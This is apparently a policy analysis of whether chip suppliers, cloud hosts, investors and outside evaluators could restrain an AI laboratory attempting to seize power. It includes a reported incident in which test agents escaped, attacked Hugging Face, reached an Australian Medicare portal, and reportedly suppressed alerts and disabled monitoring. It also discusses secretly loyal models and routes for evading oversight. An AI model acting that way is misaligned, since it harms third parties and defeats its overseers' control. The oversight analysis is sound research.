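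The strongest restraint on a cloud host cutting off an AI company may be the host's other customers. Businesses that buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft use copies that run in the host's own data centres. If Amazon disabled Anthropic's accounts, it might be able to keep those copies running, since an installed model can answer questions without its maker. A host that could promise hospitals and banks that they would notice nothing for a while would find it much easier to act. But if Anthropic's leaders tried to seize power using a loyalty hidden in Claude, the customers' copies would be part of the attempt, and Amazon would have to switch those off too to stop it.

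## Nvidia's chips and what a supplier can withhold after delivery

A cloud host needs only minutes to switch off the chips it rents out, but their manufacturer usually can't switch them off. Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI chips, sells graphics processing units (GPUs) to cloud hosts, laboratories and data-centre builders. Once delivered, a GPU will run without Nvidia's permission for anyone who holds it and has electricity, cooling and a driver (the software a computer uses to control the chip).

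Nvidia's leverage over a laboratory therefore comes mostly from the chips it has not yet delivered. It could also refuse repairs, stop software updates and withdraw its engineers. The times in this table are rough judgements.

| What the supplier withholds | When a laboratory would feel it |
|---|---|
| Chips on order | On the delivery date, often many months away |
| Repairs and replacements | Gradually, as chips fail |
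| Software updates | When a security flaw or a new kind of model calls for one |
| Engineers' help | At once on a new cluster, hardly at all on a settled one |

Laboratories need the most help from a supplier when their hardware is new. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs that trained a language model in late 2025. The team training the model first had to work around software that did not yet support the new chip. Then storage slowed down, but only when about 60 servers worked together, and engineers from five organisations, including Nvidia's Korean branch, jointly found the cause. A laboratory that lost Nvidia's help in the month its newest chips arrived might lose weeks of work, but it would lose little if its cluster had already run smoothly for a year.

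### Western airliners in Russia after 2022

Nobody has cut a frontier laboratory off from its chip supplier, but Western governments did something similar to Russia's airlines after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Airbus and Boeing stopped delivering aircraft, parts and software updates, and foreign maintenance firms such as Lufthansa Technik stopped their services. That April, Russia had 1,287 passenger aircraft, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023). The 817 foreign-made ones carried 95% of passenger traffic. Russian airlines leased about 700 of these from foreign companies and refused to return them.

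Some experts expected Russian commercial aviation to collapse within two weeks, the German broadcaster DW reported. Fourteen months after the invasion, the airlines still had 541 Western jets in service or under maintenance, according to a Reuters investigation in Cyprus Mail (2023). That was roughly the pre-war number, excluding the 75 that foreign owners had repossessed. *Russian airlines are flying high despite sanctions* (Philip, 2023) gives a lower count from another research firm, 467 jets, down from 544 a year earlier. That drop of 77 is close to the number of repossessions.

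The airlines kept flying by taking some aircraft apart for spares and by buying parts through middlemen. Romanovskiy and Tsybulina (2023), in *Why Russian Airplanes Keep Flying despite the Imposed Sanctions*, traced suppliers to the United Arab Emirates, China, Turkey and even Europe. Reuters found at least $1.2 billion of imported parts in Russian customs records for the 14 months to June 2023. A Ural Airlines Airbus was grounded in Yekaterinburg from 14 November 2022. An American-made navigation part arrived three days later, and the plane was flying again on 24 November. Oleg Panteleev, who runs an aviation think-tank in Moscow, told Reuters that the airlines needed two to three months to find new supply channels, and that after six to nine months they had enough alternatives to bring down prices and delivery times.

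The fleet did decline later, starting with the newest aircraft. By January 2025 S7, Russia's largest private airline, had grounded 31 of its 39 Airbus A320neo and A321neo jets (The Moscow Times, 2025). In the summer of 2026, the 11 largest airlines had 130 of their 673 aircraft out of service, or 19.3%, against a normal rate of about 10% (Meduza, *Nearly 20% of Russian airline fleets grounded this summer*, 2026). The Aeroflot group was close to normal, with 37 of 349 out of service, while S7 had 33 of 104 out of service, mostly because of engine trouble. Airlines with more of the newer Western aircraft have struggled most to get engines and parts (The Moscow Times, *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance*, 2026).

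Russia has had little success in replacing what it lost. It planned to build 127 new aircraft between 2023 and 2025, but airlines had received only 13 by January 2026, according to RFE/RL's *Russia Dusts Off Ukrainian-Designed, Soviet-Era Passenger Jets As Sanctions Bite*. In October, Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026) reported that Moscow had asked to lease Vietnamese aircraft with their crews. Safety has suffered too. Verkkouutiset's Finnish report *Viranomaiset myöntävät* says that Russian inspectors suspended more than 480 aircraft, about half the passenger fleet, at some point between 2023 and 2025, and that the violations they found included falsified maintenance.

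The suppliers' withdrawal took more than four years to roughly double the share of Russian aircraft on the ground. It damaged Russian aviation, but it would hardly have affected a group that needed its machines for only a month, or even a year.

### Where the comparison with chips fails

Installed chips should keep working without their maker's support more easily than airliners do, so Nvidia has less leverage after delivery than Airbus does. Unlike chips, jet engines have parts that turn at high speed and need regular replacement, and an airline that ignores a fault risks killing its passengers. When a GPU fails, the work stops for a few minutes while software moves it to another chip.

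Russian airlines also had a government that let them keep aircraft they didn't own, and neighbouring countries willing to trade with them. A laboratory in open revolt against the American government would have neither, and its middlemen would risk prison. But the police and the courts would do most of the enforcement, and could do it without Nvidia.

Competition strengthens the chip supplier's position compared with that of Airbus. An old Airbus carries as many passengers as it ever did, and no rival country was trying to overtake Russia's airlines. A frontier laboratory competes with others that install better chips every year, so it can fall behind even if all its existing chips still work.

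### How quickly AI chips fail

Many articles repeat the claim that data-centre GPUs last one to three years. It comes from an unnamed Google architect, whose identity Tom's Hardware could not verify. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces the architect's remark to what looks like a paid interview and offers some contrary evidence. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100 chips, which date from 2020. Google has said that it runs eight-year-old chips at full use. These are the companies' own statements, but replacing a whole fleet every three years would be hard to hide.

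The three-year figure makes more sense as the time a chip stays profitable. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate that an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, earned $36,000 in its second year and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth, because newer chips did far more work for the same electricity. The old chip still worked, and leaders trying to take control of a country would not switch it off just because it was losing money.

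Published failure rates are hard to compare because most count interruptions to a job, and an interruption seldom means a dead chip. A common estimate of 9% a year, which TrendForce relays, comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. During 54 days, 148 GPU faults and 72 memory faults interrupted the work:

220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9% a year.

This assumes that each fault destroyed a chip. Lablup's operators recorded ten GPU errors in 55 days, and Nvidia recommended a restart or reset for all ten. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures, cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the training processes could fix 73% of failures. At the Chinese company ByteDance, however, restarting on the same hardware fixed only 22.7%.

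Newer figures from Meta suggest a lower rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on a job with about 32,000 GPUs. Faults in the GPUs or their memory caused about 32% of the interruptions. If each server held the usual eight GPUs, that is about 3% per GPU a year. Counting every fault in a mixed category of disks and GPUs would raise it to about 5%. Meta had already removed many malfunctioning chips from the cluster, which lowered the rate.

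The small study *DumpsterCluster* (2026) followed 128 second-hand V100s, an older Nvidia chip, for a year. Of 58 incidents, eight required new hardware, and only one of those eight required a new GPU.

The highest figure comes from IBM, which reported that 2% to 5% of its hardware failed each month and that many failures had to be repaired by the vendor, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). Without repairs, 78 of every 100 machines would still work after a year at the 2% rate, and 54 at the 5% rate. Suppliers could therefore gain some leverage by withholding repairs. But IBM's figure covers hardware in general, and a laboratory could often take working parts from broken servers, as Russian airlines did with aircraft.

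Ageing is harder to measure, because nobody has run today's chips for six years. The best long record is from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Of 19,319 GPUs in its older batch, 4,220 (about 22%) failed in one of the two main ways, according to figures in *SSH-Net* (2026). *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) shows that many of these failures came at around three and a half years. Newer chips may fail more often, since they draw more power and carry more memory. *Leto* cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as A100s.

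Large operators keep spares to cover GPU failures. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) projects that clusters larger than the one it studied would need 5% to 20% extra capacity for this purpose.

 A laboratory with that much in reserve could lose its supplier and replace failed chips from its own shelves for a year or more.

### A laboratory cut off from new chips

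Suppose a supplier cuts off a laboratory that has 100 units of computing power. Assume the laboratory loses 9% of its chips a year, which is probably too high, and that a rival starts with the same computing power and multiplies it by 2.5 each year. After t years the laboratory has 100 × 0.91ᵗ units and the rival has 100 × 2.5ᵗ.

| Time since the cut-off | Cut-off laboratory | Rival | Laboratory as a share of rival |
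|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 99 | 108 | 92% |
| One year | 91 | 250 | 36% |
| Two years | 83 | 625 | 13% |

Nearly all of the gap comes from the rival's growth. Even if no chips failed, the laboratory would have only 16% of the rival's computing power after two years, compared with about 10% if 20% failed each year. Refusing repairs therefore adds little to the effect of refusing new chips.

A cut-off would have almost no effect on a 30-day attempt to seize power. It would matter more to leaders with a longer plan, because they would need AI that is clearly better than everyone else's, and a laboratory with a third of its rival's computing power would struggle to keep that lead. Their best response would be to do nothing suspicious until the last large delivery arrived. A laboratory whose AI was already improving its own software might also get more out of the same chips each month, which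 the table doesn't account for.

Nvidia could probably afford to refuse to sell to one AI company, because other buyers would take the chips while they are scarce. But Nvidia now owns shares in Anthropic, so cutting off that company could hurt its own investment. Nvidia would also need to learn of a company's plan to seize power in time to act.

### Kill switches, location checks and expiring licences

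Engineers could change this by building controls into the chips themselves. Proposals take three main forms.

Remote disabling, often called a kill switch, would let the maker or a government stop a chip anywhere by sending it a signal. A laboratory could try to block the signal by disconnecting the chip from the internet.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a way to check a chip's location using trusted servers at known places. A server sends the chip a message, the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This catches smugglers but would not reveal that a laboratory was misusing chips in the building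 where they belonged.

An expiring licence would stop a chip, or slow it down, unless its owner regularly obtained a new code from the maker. The maker could cut off a laboratory by not issuing the next code, and disconnecting the chip from the network would not help the laboratory. If each licence lasted 30 days, chips would stop between 0 and 30 days after the maker's decision, or 15 days on average. That would be fast enough to disrupt some attempts to seize power that take 30 days. The laboratory's engineers would have physical access to the chips, however, and might find a way to remove the control.

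Nvidia rejected such controls in August 2025, writing in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." Its main argument was that attackers could find and use any built-in switch. It cited the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in government access, and contrasted hard-wired controls with software that users can turn off and makers can repair, according to PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025). Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, since few foreign customers want chips that Washington can switch off. Chinese regulators had summoned its executives the week before over possible tracking functions in its H20 chips, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* notes.

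Nvidia's security argument against the switch is stronger when the concern is a seizure of power rather than smuggling. Whoever controlled the switch could stop every rival laboratory and many government systems at once. A president planning a coup would want that control, and so would a laboratory whose AI could break into Nvidia's systems. Requiring several independent bodies to approve each use would reduce this danger but also slow a legitimate cut-off.

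### Chip bills and export rules in late 2026

Congress came close to requiring some tracking of chips in December 2026. Negotiators attached three bills to the annual defence bill, and on 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

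- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require that advanced AI chips sent abroad carry location tracking or some way of monitoring inventory.
- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres. It would also give Congress more oversight of exports, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) explains.
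- The Match Act would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved an earlier version of the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, citing Bloomberg, reports that this version did not require location tracking or remote disabling. But a House committee's press release described location checks as mandatory and said the Commerce Department would study further safeguards (Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). The December version includes tracking, but no account of it mentions remote disabling or expiring licences.

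The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their reports of illegal exports (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). In November, the Commerce Department issued a rule that begins to block Chinese companies from using large clusters of chips.

These measures are aimed at China. None would let Nvidia or the government stop a chip in a US data centre, and the tracking rule covers only chips that leave the country. The measures could still matter later, because a chip that can report its location abroad already has some of the technology needed to control chips within the US.

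Nvidia has also made a large concession under pressure. An industry group it belongs to had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report chips' locations for government audits. Nvidia was in a weak position at the time, as its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned for 11 days that month over a personal scandal linked to a Singapore company under investigation for export violations. The episode suggests that a determined government can get a supplier to add controls within weeks, at least in software the supplier already has.

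### The companies behind Nvidia

Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, printing the circuits with machines from the Dutch company ASML. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that sits beside the processor. This memory caused the most interruptions in Meta's recent figures.

Nvidia's suppliers, such as TSMC and the memory makers, are further from the laboratory than Nvidia is, so their withdrawal would take longer to affect it and would hurt more bystanders. They can't easily refuse to make the parts for one laboratory's GPUs, because Nvidia sells the same GPU to everyone. TSMC could single out a laboratory that had designed its own chip, since nobody else would use that design. A laboratory that stops buying from Nvidia therefore still depends on a manufacturer, as does Google, which designs its own chips. In all these cases, chips already installed would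 keep running.

ASML has more influence over equipment it has already sold, because its machines need expert maintenance. An early version of the Match Act would have banned ASML's staff from servicing restricted machines in China. The final text requires them to get American permission instead, Eastland reports. Lawmakers evidently thought that withholding service could hurt a chip factory. If ASML stopped servicing TSMC's machines, production would fall and every AI company would eventually run short of chips, but a company whose data centres were already full of them would be among the last affected.

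### Who owns a chip and who houses it

A laboratory can use chips owned by one company in a building owned and run by another. The chips' owner has legal rights over them, and the building's operator can physically shut them down.

| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Who could stop them at once |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory rents computing from a cloud host | Usually the host | The host |
| Laboratory leases chips that an operator houses | A leasing company | The operator or the electricity supplier |
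| Laboratory buys chips and rents space for them | The laboratory | The operator or the electricity supplier |
| Laboratory owns both chips and building | The laboratory | The electricity supplier |

Owning equipment can give a company little power over it when someone else has possession. Foreign leasing companies immediately demanded their aircraft back from Russia's airlines but recovered only 75, presumably ones that were outside Russia at the time. The company that owns Anthropic's leased Broadcom chips would be better placed, because American courts would enforce its rights. But even after a default, it could take weeks to get a court order and have it carried out at the data centre.

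Nvidia may be gaining some of the power that comes with housing chips, through its lease on the Texas site from which Lambda is to supply Anthropic. Depending on the terms, a leaseholder might be able to shut out a tenant or refuse to renew an agreement. A chip maker can't do either to a customer that has bought its chips and houses them itself.

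## OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and what outsiders could learn

A landlord, lender or chip maker has to find out that something is wrong before it can decide to cut off a laboratory. A break-in in July 2026 gives a rough idea of how long that takes. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from a test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's leaders did not order the attack, and the company took a week after it ended to work out that its own agents were responsible, so the incident is not evidence of whether executives would try to seize power. But it was serious misconduct inside a frontier laboratory, and the dates on which outsiders learned of it are known.

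### From the attack to the outside report

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The behaviour that led to the attack emerges in OpenAI's research environment |
| 18 June | OpenAI agents gain access to an Australian Medicare portal |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this |
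| August | OpenAI learns of the Medicare access |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside researchers publish reports on the attack |
| 10 September | OpenAI reports the Medicare access to Australia |

The dates of the attack and of OpenAI's finding come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and the May date from CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Hugging Face noticed the attack because the agents were in its systems. According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face's staff had already stopped the agents and begun to reconstruct the attack when OpenAI got in touch. OpenAI's security team had separately noticed odd activity on its own side. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face already had.

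The public therefore learned of the attack five days after it began, and learned five days after that whose agents had carried it out. Australia waited much longer, because OpenAI did not know about the Medicare access until August and reported it 84 days after it happened. The Australian case is probably the better guide to a plot by a company's leaders. A ministry that had bought a model with a hidden loyalty would not have noticed anything wrong, and the leaders would not want to tell it. News that took 84 days to arrive would come too late to stop the hypothetical 30-day attempt.

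Even the outside investigation depended on OpenAI's permission. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers had two days on site at first and six in all. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

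The outside report covered a week of events, which excluded the earlier period when OpenAI missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) found those signs in OpenAI's own report. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them, but leaders hiding a crime would have left them out, and the outside report could not have revealed them.

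A government can compel a company to disclose information that its partners can only request. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena in October and sued the company on 16 November. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The count is OpenAI's own, and most of the incidents were probably far less serious than the July attack. Bonta alleges in the complaint, as quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the true extent of the risk is still unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent. OpenAI responded that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every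 major laboratory has. No court has ruled on the claims.

### What partners heard and what they did

In its July notice, OpenAI said it had contacted Hugging Face, the owners of other accounts that the agents had used, and the maker of a software product in which the agents had found a flaw. OpenAI also briefed its Safety and Security Committee. The notice doesn't mention separate briefings for investors, cloud hosts or large customers. OpenAI may have briefed them privately, and Microsoft would have had an obvious reason to ask. But Microsoft no longer had an observer on OpenAI's board, so it didn't regularly attend the meetings where directors would have discussed the incident.

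The funding talks with MGX and BlackRock and the agreements in Abu Dhabi came after the incident, which suggests that OpenAI's big partners were still willing to work with it. A customer could still have quietly paused a contract, or a fund could have asked for a lower price.

Reported revenue also rose, by about 75% in 47 days. Unnamed sources put OpenAI's annualized revenue at over $40 billion on 13 August and near $70 billion on 29 September. If both figures are right and measure the same thing, any customers who left took away much less revenue than new sales brought in. As with Anthropic's growth in the spring, the figures can't show how many left. The total would have been the same if customers worth $5 billion a year had gone and others had added $35 billion. The two reports may also have counted different things, since "recurring" revenue usually leaves out one-off sales.

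Customers who stayed may have judged the incident sensibly. The agents attacked another company during an internal test, and a bank that used ChatGPT had lost nothing. Anthropic had also disclosed break-ins by its own models, so switching to a rival would have been disruptive without making customers much safer. The revenue figures are therefore weak evidence of how customers would react to an executive's coup, which would be deliberate and would threaten them directly. The figures do suggest that customers won't leave over a general worry that a laboratory has lost control of something, which is roughly how the early signs of a plot might look from outside.

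### What investors normally see

A large venture investor's contract with a private company usually entitles it to yearly and quarterly accounts and a budget, and lets it visit the company and question its officers. The contract often also lets the company withhold trade secrets, and withhold information from investors that compete with it. The second exception matters more at an AI laboratory than elsewhere, because the cloud hosts that invest in it build competing models. An investor with a director on the board learns more, since directors receive board papers and can question management. But directors owe duties to the company, so they can't pass on everything.

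OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so their shareholders may also ask to inspect company records. A shareholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing must show a credible basis for suspecting it, so this right helps someone who already has some evidence. In March 2025 Delaware narrowed the records that shareholders can normally demand to formal ones such as minutes, board papers and annual accounts, which would not include a plan that executives never put before the board.

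Listed companies must disclose more to the public. They publish audited accounts each year and unaudited ones each quarter, and they must report some events within days. An American rule requires a listed company to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would think it important. OpenAI was not listed in July, so the rule didn't apply. The rule does apply to Anthropic, which is now listed, but the four days start only when Anthropic itself decides that an incident is material. The rule also concerns harm to the company's own systems and data, so an intrusion into a foreign government's portal might fall outside it.

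These disclosures are designed to show investors how a company is doing financially. A laboratory's accounts show that it spent billions on compute for research, but nobody could tell from them whether that research included training a model to obey one person.

### How FTX's investors missed the missing money

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded in 2019 by Sam Bankman-Fried, shows that investors can miss misconduct even when it concerns money. Customers deposited money to trade, and FTX let Alameda Research, a trading firm Bankman-Fried also owned, spend it on Alameda's own trades, loans and investments. When FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, about $8 billion of customers' money was missing.

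The Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Bankman-Fried had raised more than $1.8 billion from investors while hiding this arrangement. He told them that FTX had strict automatic risk controls but not that Alameda was exempt. Temasek, a Singapore state investment company that put in $275 million, said it had spent about eight months examining FTX and had read audited accounts that showed a profit. None of the big investors had a seat on FTX's board.

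The fraud ended soon after 2 November, when the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's leaked balance sheet, much of which consisted of a token that FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX was bankrupt nine days after the article appeared. Partners could have deterred Bankman-Fried only if he had expected this, and he evidently didn't.

Microsoft and Amazon would probably look harder than FTX's investors, who may have been careless in a boom. They also have engineers who work with the laboratories every day, which no FTX investor had. But auditors have centuries of practice at finding missing money and can check whether deposits are in the bank, whereas preparations to seize power would leave no gap in a laboratory's accounts. Forethought's list of ways to hide economic power includes using a company owned by an ally. Alameda was such a company, and the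 arrangement worked for about three years.

### Models that never leave the company

A model that OpenAI never meant to release was the main driver of the July attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as an internal-only research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's public models. For the test, OpenAI had also turned off safeguards that it uses in its products, and its technical report concludes that those safeguards would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Customers who judged OpenAI by ChatGPT were therefore judging it by a different model that had those safeguards.

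*AI Behind Closed Doors*, published in April 2025 by Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems, defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The paper argues that outsiders will see less and less. A new model always exists inside the company before anyone else can use it. If it is good at AI research, its most valuable use may be to help build the next model, because this lets a leading company pull further ahead. Selling it brings in revenue but shows competitors what it can do and uses up scarce chips. The company may therefore release its best models later, or never.

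When a company keeps a model internal, its partners can see much less of what it is doing. Customers can't test the model, and investors see only a research budget. A cloud host can tell that its chips are in use but not what for. Journalists and academics, who find many of the faults in public models, can't examine it either. The paper acknowledges that there was no public evidence on whether companies were running internal models with little scrutiny. OpenAI has since provided some. According to Bonta's complaint, it disclosed in October 2026 that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If OpenAI's own monitoring could fail in this way, its partners have little chance of seeing what happens inside the company.

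Apollo's paper proposed that companies share information about internal models with selected government agencies and cleared staff, and suggested that the companies might get access to energy and help with security in return. It also reviewed more than 20 enacted or proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union and found that most used the word "deploy" in a way that could cover internal use. Under either approach, investors, hosts and customers would learn of a problem only if an agency acted on it.

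### Outside evaluators inside the laboratories

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such a test could not have caught the July incident, which happened much earlier in development. On 12 September Amodei promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

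Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was beginning to receive employee-level access. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, but NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes terms that leave METR fairly free to publish. OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing its own programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's critical review, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), give details of OpenAI's agreements.

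| Laboratory and evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Six staff, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | The chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Needs approval |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Six staff for four months, with limits on whom they may talk to | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, though not because a finding is unfavourable |
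| OpenAI: Transluce | Six weeks on site with OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Conclusions for the company and the public |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run; a second study, of monitoring, agreed only in outline | Subject to agreed terms |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | Analysis of models' inner workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

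Most critics accept that OpenAI chose capable evaluators but object to the terms. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that evaluators may ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise, and he seems to be right.

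The rules on conversations would matter most if leaders were planning to seize power, because a worried employee would be the most likely source of a warning. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. These rules protect trade secrets and are tolerable for ordinary safety research, but in a plot, the duty to inform OpenAI would let the plotters find out who was talking to Apollo.

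Employees also had a recent reason to be cautious about talking to outsiders. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. One was Mikita Balesni, a co-author of Apollo's 2025 paper. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he wrote that the company had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way the dismissals may well make other employees talk less.

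The evaluators are also looking for a different danger. Apollo's task at OpenAI is to find out whether models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But a model trained to be secretly loyal to the chief executive would be doing what its developer intended. Apollo might still find such loyalty by chance, since a team that reads training data and flagged behaviour for four months could notice odd examples. METR's six staff at Anthropic have broader access and would have a better chance.

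Evaluators can also report how much a company's internal work has sped up. On 5 November METR published a separate study, based on internal data and interviews, which found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). The study appeared two weeks before the listing, so investors could read it first. Anthropic had redacted details of what was driving the speed-up, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check.

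Outside evaluators may help a company's partners most because their removal would serve as a warning. If Anthropic ended METR's access without a good reason, compute hosts and investors would have a public sign of trouble, perhaps long before any attempt to seize power. A fixed-term pilot, such as Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI, is less useful for this because outsiders will learn nothing when the evaluators leave as planned.

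## SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta, whose AI laboratories depend less on outsiders

OpenAI and Anthropic rent their data centres, raise money from outsiders and have begun to admit outside evaluators. Some of their strongest rivals can do without most of this because they are part of larger companies that fund them. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, became part of the rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has its own laboratory.

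Economists call it vertical integration when one owner holds several stages of production, in this case the AI laboratory together with its chips, data centres, funding or customers.

| | SpaceX | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Starlink's profits, rent for computing power, shares and debt | Advertising, about 73% of revenue in 2025, and cloud sales | Advertising, about 98% of revenue in 2025 |
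| Chips | Nvidia's, bought order by order | Its own designs, and Nvidia's | Mostly Nvidia's and AMD's, some of its own design |
| Data centres | Its own, and some rented cloud capacity | Its own, and some rented capacity | Its own, and some leased or rented |
| Users | About 550 million a month on X and Grok | Billions, through Search, Android and YouTube | More than three billion people a day |
| Votes | Elon Musk, about 82% | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, just over half between them | Mark Zuckerberg, about 61% |

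### SpaceX, owner of one laboratory and landlord of another

xAI used to depend on investors much as OpenAI does. It raised $20 billion in January 2026, and a month later it joined a company with a profitable business. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), part of the prospectus for its June listing, combines the two companies' accounts for 2025. The AI unit, which includes the social network X, lost $6.4 billion from operations that year, while the unit that sells Starlink satellite internet earned $4.4 billion. The laboratory no longer has to persuade venture firms to cover its losses. It has to persuade Musk.

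Since then the AI unit has found another source of money in renting its data centres to other developers. It made its first operating profit, $431 million, in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $7.56 billion, according to The Business Times' *SpaceX profit beats estimates on 161% revenue jump*. Most of that revenue was rent, according to Sriram (2026) in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. Anthropic accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's total revenue of $14.58 billion, or about $5 billion, which is equal to two-thirds of the AI unit's revenue. If Anthropic had paid nothing and costs had stayed the same, the unit would have lost about $4.6 billion in three months.

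Anthropic is therefore both a rival of Musk's laboratory and its biggest source of income. Its departure would hurt, but SpaceX would keep the chips. According to the prospectus, the capacity that Anthropic rented in May amounted to about 325,000 Nvidia chips, and SpaceX told investors that it could take this capacity back for its own projects. The chips are in Musk's buildings, so he could get more computing power quickly by ending Anthropic's access. An independent laboratory trying to seize power would have to worry that its host might cut it off, whereas SpaceX could cut off a competitor and expand its own laboratory at the same time.

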